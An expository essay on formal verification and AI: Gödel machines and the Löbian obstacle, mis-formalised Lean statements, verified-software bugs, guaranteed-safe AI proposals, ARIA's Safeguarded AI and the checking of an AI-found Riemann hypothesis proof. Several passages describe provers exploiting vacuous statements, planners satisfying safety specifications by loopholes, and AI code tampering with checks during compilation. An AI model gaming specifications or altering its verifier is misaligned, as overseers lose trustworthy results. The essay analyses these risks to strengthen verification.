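The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what people know about its environment, and a *utility function*, which measures success and penalizes computing time. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier theorems, or record an observed part of the machine's memory as a theorem. They have no instruction for inserting an unjustified line, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

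A proof-writing program can also propose new software, called the *switchprog*. The machine then looks for a proof of a *target theorem*:

> Switching to the switchprog now has higher expected utility than continuing to run the present software.

When a proof of a target theorem appears and there is still time to act on it, the machine hands control to the switchprog.

Schmidhuber's search method gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. If some program would find the required proofs quickly, this method is slower by at most a constant factor, but that factor is about 10^30 for a program with probability 2^−100. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will replace this searcher with a better one early on.

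According to the main theorem, if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal". This is because the target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, and the second option includes every better rewrite the present searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those rewrites were worth more, the target theorem would be false.

For this step, the axioms must be true of the machine and its surroundings. This is the fourth condition that Kang and Kim list. Consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can imply a false target theorem, which the machine could then prove. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, a certain input adds 3 to the total reward. If the actual device gives no reward for that input, the machine may correctly derive that it should rewrite itself to seek the input, and end up worse off.

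"Globally optimal" means only that, under the given utility function, switching to the new program is better than waiting for what the present searcher would find. The new program need not be the best possible one, or good by any other standard.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the Gödel machine will ever improve itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. Some improvements should be easy to prove useful, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead.

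Recent self-improving programs mostly do without such proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions with better benchmark scores. It reports that a high score is an imperfect guide to which version will produce the best descendants.

### The Löbian obstacle

Many desirable rewrites of a Gödel machine would replace its software with a better reasoner that continues to make changes. Löb's theorem makes it hard to prove that such a successor is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, in 2013.

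Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent might reason like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can prove line 1 by studying the successor's code, but by Löb's theorem T cannot prove line 2. It could avoid line 2 by proving now that each of the successor's future actions is safe, but then it would have to predict everything the successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the term "Vingean Principle" for the rule that an account of trust must not require such prediction. Fallenstein and Soares have the same aim in a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They want an agent to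 reason reliably about its future versions even though those versions may be far more intelligent than it is.

In Harrison's approach, the simplest way around the obstacle, the agent reasons in a stronger system than its successor and proves the successor's system sound. The successor must then build something weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the one before, though it may be faster. An agent that starts ten levels above the weakest system can approve a line of ten successors, but the last of them cannot approve any.

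One might instead let the agent reason in a way that allows it to trust successors that use the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive versions of this lead to the *procrastination paradox*. In the paradox, an agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button, today or on any later day. The agent reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will act only if it has a proof that the button gets pressed, so the agent can safely leave the job to that version. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

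Researchers have found constructions that avoid both problems. *Vingean Reflection* names two, parametric polymorphism and the "consistency waterfall". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of this programme in HOL4. They assume a large cardinal exists and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in that model, so for suitable statements they can pass from "this is provable" to "this is true". Their method for trusting a series of successors, *model polymorphism*, needs an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. This approach therefore requires stronger axioms, which people must accept without proof.

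Another proposal is to weaken the logic so that the proof of Löb's theorem fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines which assumptions of that proof cause the conflict. Banning self-referential sentences such as L is unattractive, because people can reason about them and any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. The proof also assumes that an agent can combine the things it has proved and can recognise that it has proved them. Any ordinary proof system with a mechanical checker and enough arithmetic satisfies both assumptions, so a logic without them would differ considerably from ordinary ones. Limiting the length of proofs does not easily avoid the problem either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length.

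The agent could also believe that its logic is sound without proving it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that anyone who acts on a logic's conclusions already holds this belief and can extend it to other agents' proofs. This seems to describe accurately how mathematicians treat one another's proofs, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for a line of successors. If the successor may also act on its belief that T is sound, it is in effect reasoning in T plus that belief, and the original agent must also believe that this larger system is sound.

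Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem altogether, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski and colleagues sketch results in which, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that success depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues also assume that no policy looks better overall while its individual actions look worse. They call this second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it practically assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Agents that reason with probabilities also give up the certainty that made proofs attractive.

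An agent that remains in place can avoid the problem more easily by checking each derivation in T that its successor produces. It can then adopt the conclusion without assuming that everything T proves is true. It needs line 2 only to approve the successor's proofs in advance. A mathematician who runs a new prover's output through an old kernel is doing the same thing. However, the old checker has to check every proof before anyone acts on it, for as long as the successor runs.

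## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

A valid proof of the wrong statement passes the kernel, a check of the axioms used and any number of extra checkers, because none of these can test whether the statement is the one the author intended.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well-formed.

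This kind of mistake usually comes to light. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove the false statement, and anyone who tries will probably notice the counterexample. (Anyone who lets a prover settle the question either way should read the result carefully before announcing that Fermat was wrong.) A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because then the proof succeeds. Compare three versions:

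```
theorem A (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

theorem B (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

theorem C (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c < 0) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Version A is false, and version B is the real theorem. Version C differs from B by a single character, which requires c to be a natural number below 0. No such number exists, so the hypotheses cannot all hold, and anything follows from them. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. Version C has a one-line proof, and `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious.

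A definition that nothing satisfies has the same effect. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. If somebody defined "finite simple group" with a condition that no group meets, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would be true even if the list were blank.

### How often statements are wrong

About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and sometimes the code proves an intermediate result instead. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the written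 and formal versions of many results in the release differ "in subtle or significant ways".

Similar faults occur in benchmarks, the problem collections that developers use to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. The checks established a definite defect in 398 cases, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these were in ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms that a prover could cite instead of constructing a proof. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 definite defects among 5,560 problems.

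These figures are not error rates. Several of the 13 versions share problems, so the same fault may count more than once. The checks can also miss faults, because they detect only certain kinds, and a statement can pass them all and still mean something other than its author intended.

Most of the warnings concern arithmetic. In Lean, division and subtraction must return a value for every input, so the library defines one even where ordinary mathematics does not.

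| Operation | What Lean computes | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 2 / 0 = 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 2 − 3 = 0 | 796 |
| Roots and logarithms outside their usual range | √(−1) = 0 | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers | 7 / 2 = 3 | 538 |

Some warnings are harmless, since dividing by n is fine if the hypotheses exclude n = 0. But n − 3 + 3 = n, which looks true, is false in Lean's natural numbers when n is 2, because 2 − 3 is 0 and 0 + 3 is 3.

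Zero also caused an error in a CombiBench problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean statement expressed "N is the smallest period" partly by requiring that no number below N be a period. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, which made the problem trivial to prove.

Sometimes the original statement is wrong, and a faithful translation reproduces the mistake. A ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side of the formula should be u + x√3. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2. The correct left side is then 2 + √3, which matches the right side for n = 1, while the printed one is 1 + 2√3.

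These faults can distort a prover's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and its overall score won't show how far they cancel out.

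### Erdős problems with easy proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Google DeepMind hosts a repository of such problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the repository, distinguishes three sources of faults: the translation may be wrong, the original may leave out details that readers are supposed to fill in, or the original may not say what its author intended.

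In November 2025 Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours and without human help. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked Lean's online forum whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. The caution was justified, because Aristotle had proved an easier version of the problem. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known theorem, but nobody had noticed this before Aristotle's proof.

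The Lean translation of Problem 480 had a mistake. The problem asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m and n for which the terms x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ and xₘ differ by at most 1/(√5 · n). The Lean version required m to be non-zero when it should have required this of n. When n = 0, the two terms are the same, so they differ by 0, and the bound is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0. Every non-zero m therefore gives a valid pair, and the statement is trivially true. The mathematician John Baez describes Aristotle's proof as trivial and based on this formalisation error.

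Provers tend to find such faults before they find real solutions, because a search finds short proofs soonest. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 open problems on a list have become trivial by mistake. A prover that can solve 1% of the genuine problems will solve about ten of them, along with all 20 trivial ones. About two-thirds of its reported solutions will then not solve the intended problem, even though only 2% of the statements were faulty. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as with bugs in a checker.

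The same tendency makes provers useful for testing statements. The maintainers of the DeepMind repository periodically run AI systems on it and revise statements found to be faulty. Problem 978 is to determine whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalise it showed that it needed more hypotheses. For instance, if the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is obviously no, so the new version excludes that case.

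### Checking a statement

Somebody has to read the formal statement, so it helps if there is little to read. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalises research papers and takes its target theorems from a separate file. In a test on two papers, the system wrote about 27,000 lines of Lean to prove seven theorems. A reader can find out what it proved by reading only those seven statements and the definitions they use.

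The definitions can be much longer than the statements. Using Mathlib's definitions, which experts have carefully checked, saves a great deal of work. Avigad and colleagues argue for building a large, high-quality shared library instead of formalising everything as fast as possible, mainly because formal mathematics has little value if nobody uses it. Use also tests the definitions, since somebody who builds on a wrong one will sooner or later find that an expected theorem is false.

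Authors can run such tests deliberately by proving small lemmas about a new definition, such as that a familiar example satisfies it and a familiar non-example does not. For a theorem with several hypotheses, they should find at least one case where all the hypotheses hold. Version C of Fermat's theorem fails that test immediately. Isabelle's Nitpick tool automates part of this work by using SAT solvers to look for small counterexamples.

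Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend switching off a Lean feature called auto-implicit, which may silently treat a mistyped variable name as a new variable. The statement then compiles with a different meaning, and the mistake shows up only when someone finds the theorem oddly easy or impossible to prove.

Another useful check is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language without looking at the original, and then compare the two. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case where translating back revealed a difference in the proof rather than the statement. ChatGPT had drafted an argument that relied on a function being injective. Aristotle had already produced a complete Lean proof when the mathematicians noticed that ChatGPT's function was not injective. They translated the Lean proof back and found that Aristotle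 had replaced the function with one that worked. The Lean proof therefore established the theorem but did not confirm ChatGPT's argument.

Language models can help with the comparison, but they raise many false alarms. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known mismatches and wrongly flagged about three other items for each mismatch it caught.

For some theorems, just reading the statement and the definitions it depends on is a serious project. The company Axiom announced in 2026 that its AI had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define terms in the theorem, including most of the sporadic groups. These are the exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. At a hundred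 lines an hour, an expert would need 56 hours to read the crucial lines. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

Test lemmas would make definitions easier to check. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that many. A proof that the group in the library is simple and has 7,920 elements would therefore show that it is the intended group, without anyone having to study its definition line by line.

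Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If the library had left out a sporadic group, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof gives less protection against a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then be easier to prove and the proof would still work.

A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Until somebody proves or disproves the Lean statement, people have to judge whether it matches the conjecture by reading and testing it.

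### Verified software

Engineers verify a program by proving that it meets its specification. The specification can be wrong or incomplete, and the proof may not cover the whole program. Tests of verified software have found faults mostly in the unproved parts.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in its verified optimisation passes and found none. According to kirancodes.me, the lesson is that verification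 works where people apply it.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017 after studying three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, which didn't behave as the proofs assumed. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

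A more recent case is lean-zip, the verified compression library in kirancodes.me's test. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The tester removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that Claude would not know it was verified, then had Claude attack it over a weekend. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

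They did find two faults outside the proofs. One was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, and the other was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. That code reads a file's size from the archive's header and tries to reserve that much memory without checking whether the number is plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a file size of several exabytes crashes the program.

Even where it applies, the main theorem alone does not rule out a "compression" program that leaves all data unchanged. It also covers only data that the library has compressed, while an attacker can send any bytes. The library's other proofs fill some of these gaps, but someone first had to think of what to prove.

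Attackers look for what a specification leaves out. MIRI describes how Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA encryption system in 1998 by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Others have extracted secrets by measuring a computer's power consumption. A security proof doesn't cover such attacks unless its model includes error messages and power consumption.

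### Guaranteed safe AI

An AI system that acts in the world can cause harm in many more ways than a compression library. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give such systems quantitative safety guarantees, which they build from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
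- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The system itself can remain a neural network nobody understands, as with a prover whose results go through a checker.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model could be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a model that experts have audited, or one proved consistent with the laws of physics. The most rigorous specification would be a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require that much. A few precise rules may be enough for a system with a narrow task.

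For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked set of rules and a world model that covers the road, the weather and other people. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules that rely on weaker assumptions.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use proofs to control far more of the world. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and powerful hardware would run nothing else. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a safety proof. As in pure mathematics, people could rely on these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them.

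They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks. An AI would learn how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people can verify. In the recorded talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. A network learned to add numbers, an automatic method extracted a Python program from it, and the verification language Dafny helped prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

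Unlike addition, "harm" has no obvious specification. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which matches people's judgement in ordinary situations can stop matching it once a capable system optimises for that measure. Aristotle's treatment of problem 480 is a small example. Similarly, a planner that looks for the easiest way to satisfy a safety specification may find one that the specification's writers forgot to rule out.

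### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees of this kind. The main obstacle is that the model must fit the real system. The engineers behind NASA's Perseverance rover verified properties of its landing software, but not the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

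Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence cannot harm anybody would require simulating years of its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take a million times as much.

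A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could specify this by comparing each requested sequence with a list, which requires no model of the human body. But the guarantee would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list. Dickson's criticism does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro, who want biochemical design systems to prove their designs safe for humans.

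Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection partly by saying that a world model can include its own chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Estimating ε still requires evidence about the world rather than a proof.

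People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is to allow for a whole range of behaviour. A self-driving car's model might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to two metres per second. Somebody standing four metres from the car's path could then reach it in two seconds, and the car must be safe even if they do. This works for pedestrians because physics limits how they can move. It is less clear what limits to set on people's reactions to a chatbot. If the model allows every possible reaction, hardly any reply is provably safe, and if it allows only the likely ones, the guarantee again depends on predicting how people will behave.

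They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, replies that developers still have to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong, and adds that even small language models are far too large for current tools to verify.

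Writing the assumptions down helps critics find mistakes in them. It can also give false confidence, because a failure probability of one in a million looks equally precise whether the model behind it is good or bad.

Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Kang and Kim, Omohundro wants engineers to design systems with verification in mind, and argues that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life. The main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys.

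Other commenters agreed that a program can be proved safe from attack, but doubted that it can be proved harmless to everything else. One asked how to show that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover all the software the program might contact. Another pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own hardware in secret. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs could be a huge problem, and said that the end state he has in mind requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

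Dickson asks how a buyer would know, even with a perfect proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and a user who reaches a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme at first, and it originally planned to demonstrate safe AI in areas such as energy and supply chains. The AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked mathematical guarantees.

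In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the Safeguarded AI programme dropped a planned project to train specialised AI because general models were likely to acquire the same abilities. It put more money into tools for modelling and verification instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

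This fits Dickson's view that verification works best on software, but ARIA gives other reasons. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, and companies made powerful models widely available, contrary to one of the programme's assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme still hopes to verify physical systems eventually.

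Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. So far that seems right. AI now writes enormous formal proofs. Ammann's plan warns that as verification grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. The plan therefore funds tools that help people write specifications and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also treats Dickson's question about matching a proof to the right machine as an open problem.

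World models that AI learns from data are at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes building models accurate enough to plan with and simple enough to verify. It points to early methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the detailed one. Such a measurement could supply part of the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, but not the part that comes from situations nobody has observed.

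ARIA can test its guarantees sooner in cybersecurity, where the environment is mostly other software. ARIA's 2026 funding call had one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.

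## Learned provers and the check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

In pure mathematics, people can agree on a formal statement and then have a neural network search for a proof. The network is the heuristic, and it writes steps or proofs that Lean accepts or rejects. The accepted proofs become training data, so the network makes better suggestions in the next round.

Suppose a network makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. It will solve about 630 of the problems and produce about 1,000 valid proofs, along with 99,000 failures. Training on all the attempts would mostly teach the network to repeat its mistakes. But if the checker is sound, every proof it accepts is correct, despite the high failure rate.

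### AlphaProof and its successors

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the core of the system that narrowly missed gold at the 2024 Olympiad. DeepMind published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. The method is modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The training loop has four steps:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, which yields millions of formal statements.
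2. The network tries to prove or disprove each statement. It suggests steps and estimates how promising the resulting goals are, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try next.
3. Lean carries out the steps and rejects any that don't work.
4. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs it has found, and the loop starts again.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before returning to the original. At the Olympiad this took days, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems.

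Lean rejects invalid proof steps, but it doesn't detect the network's other errors. If the network underestimates a promising goal, the search tries other goals first and may run out of time. If a problem is mistranslated into Lean, the network works on a different problem from the original. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because a valid proof of an unintended statement is still a valid example. They would matter in a competition, so people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

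*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026) describes a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, which keeps a collection of unfinished proofs. Language models edit these proofs and can pass single subgoals to AlphaProof. Other models rank the unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty to decide which to develop. Nobody checks the rankings, but a bad ranking only wastes effort, because the finished proof still has to pass Lean's check.

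AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%. Adamczewski then ran general-purpose language models on the same conjectures, with a few simple tools and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. These models were a few months newer than the one inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't show that elaborate search is useless.

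The choice of acceptance test slightly changed the number of conjectures counted as proved. Adamczewski used SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs for 147 conjectures, and then rechecked everything that model had submitted with `comparator`. `comparator` rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected for lack of time or memory, so the total fell to 144.

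Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems and gave five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. Every model had full control of the machine it worked on, so it could have altered its own copy of Lean or Mathlib. This would not have affected the check, because only the text of the proof left that machine, and a separate machine with a clean copy of Lean checked it.

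### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to its expected value.

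On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of Lean files, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contained about 17 million lines and no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a version in ordinary language with Claude, but chose not to publish it; it ran to more than 250,000 pages. In the note, Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

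Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on Xena to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Is the statement right?

Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Written slightly differently, it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ,                              -- for every complex s,
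  riemannZeta s = 0 →                 -- if ζ(s) is zero,
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →     -- s is not −2, −4, …
  s ≠ 1 →                             -- and s is not 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                        -- its real part is ½
```

Without the third line the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The statement also requires that s is not 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however, and because Lean sets 1/0 to 0, Mathlib's definition gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977.

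Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that the first announced version of the definition lacked this condition, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference.

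Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's release, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit the proof.

Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, gives an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every number above 5,040. Maier reports that Alpöge's theorem, combined with an existing Lean proof, yields this inequality. This is another reason for confidence, because a formal statement that was accidentally too weak would not have been enough to derive it.

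Alpöge's library also proves four other theorems. Three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The L-function statements came with the release, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1, because they would be false without that restriction. For example, the sum 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … over odd numbers equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), and the first factor is zero at s = 0 and at points about 9.06 apart along the whole line of numbers with real part 0.

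All five statements, with Mathlib's definition and the list of axioms, take up 24 lines. They still depend on the definition of `riemannZeta` and the definitions it uses, but those are in Mathlib, where experts had already checked them.

### Does the code compile?

AI-generated Lean code can do anything while it compiles, including deleting the user's files, so Buzzard recommends compiling it in a sandbox. Large amounts of code can also be hard to compile. Before Anthropic announced its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it asked Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard's machine quickly ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to make any claims about the code until it had compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that compiling the 13.4 million lines on that machine still took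 nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The code compiled and passed `comparator`.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules, each a file of Lean code, had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled them too and obtained the same exported proof.

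Compiling the code is mostly a way of obtaining that export, which anyone can then check without the original source.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can contain a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` but prove something else. For example, it could define its own `riemannZeta` as a function that is always 1. That function has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be vacuously true, and the theorem statement would still look correct.

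`comparator` rules this out by working from two files. The *challenge* is a trusted file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The *solution* is the untrusted file with a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool does the following:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It collects every definition that the challenge's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, and confirms that each is the same in the solution.
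4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel.

A fake `riemannZeta` would fail the third step. The challenge for the Riemann hypothesis was a short file that listed the five theorems and imported only Mathlib. Both `comparator` and a similar mode of con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched it. Every theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

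The challenge has to be trustworthy, so users must not compile the solution outside the sandbox beforehand. If they did, code in the solution could alter the challenge, and the tool would then confirm a match with the wrong statement. Sutherland's challenge matched one that another project had built and published independently.

Comparing files works less well when the challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose the prover must supply a proposition X, meant to be simply "true" or "false", and prove that X is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Lean therefore requires that every such answer be checked further, possibly by a person. Alpöge's theorems left no definitions open.

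### Does the proof pass?

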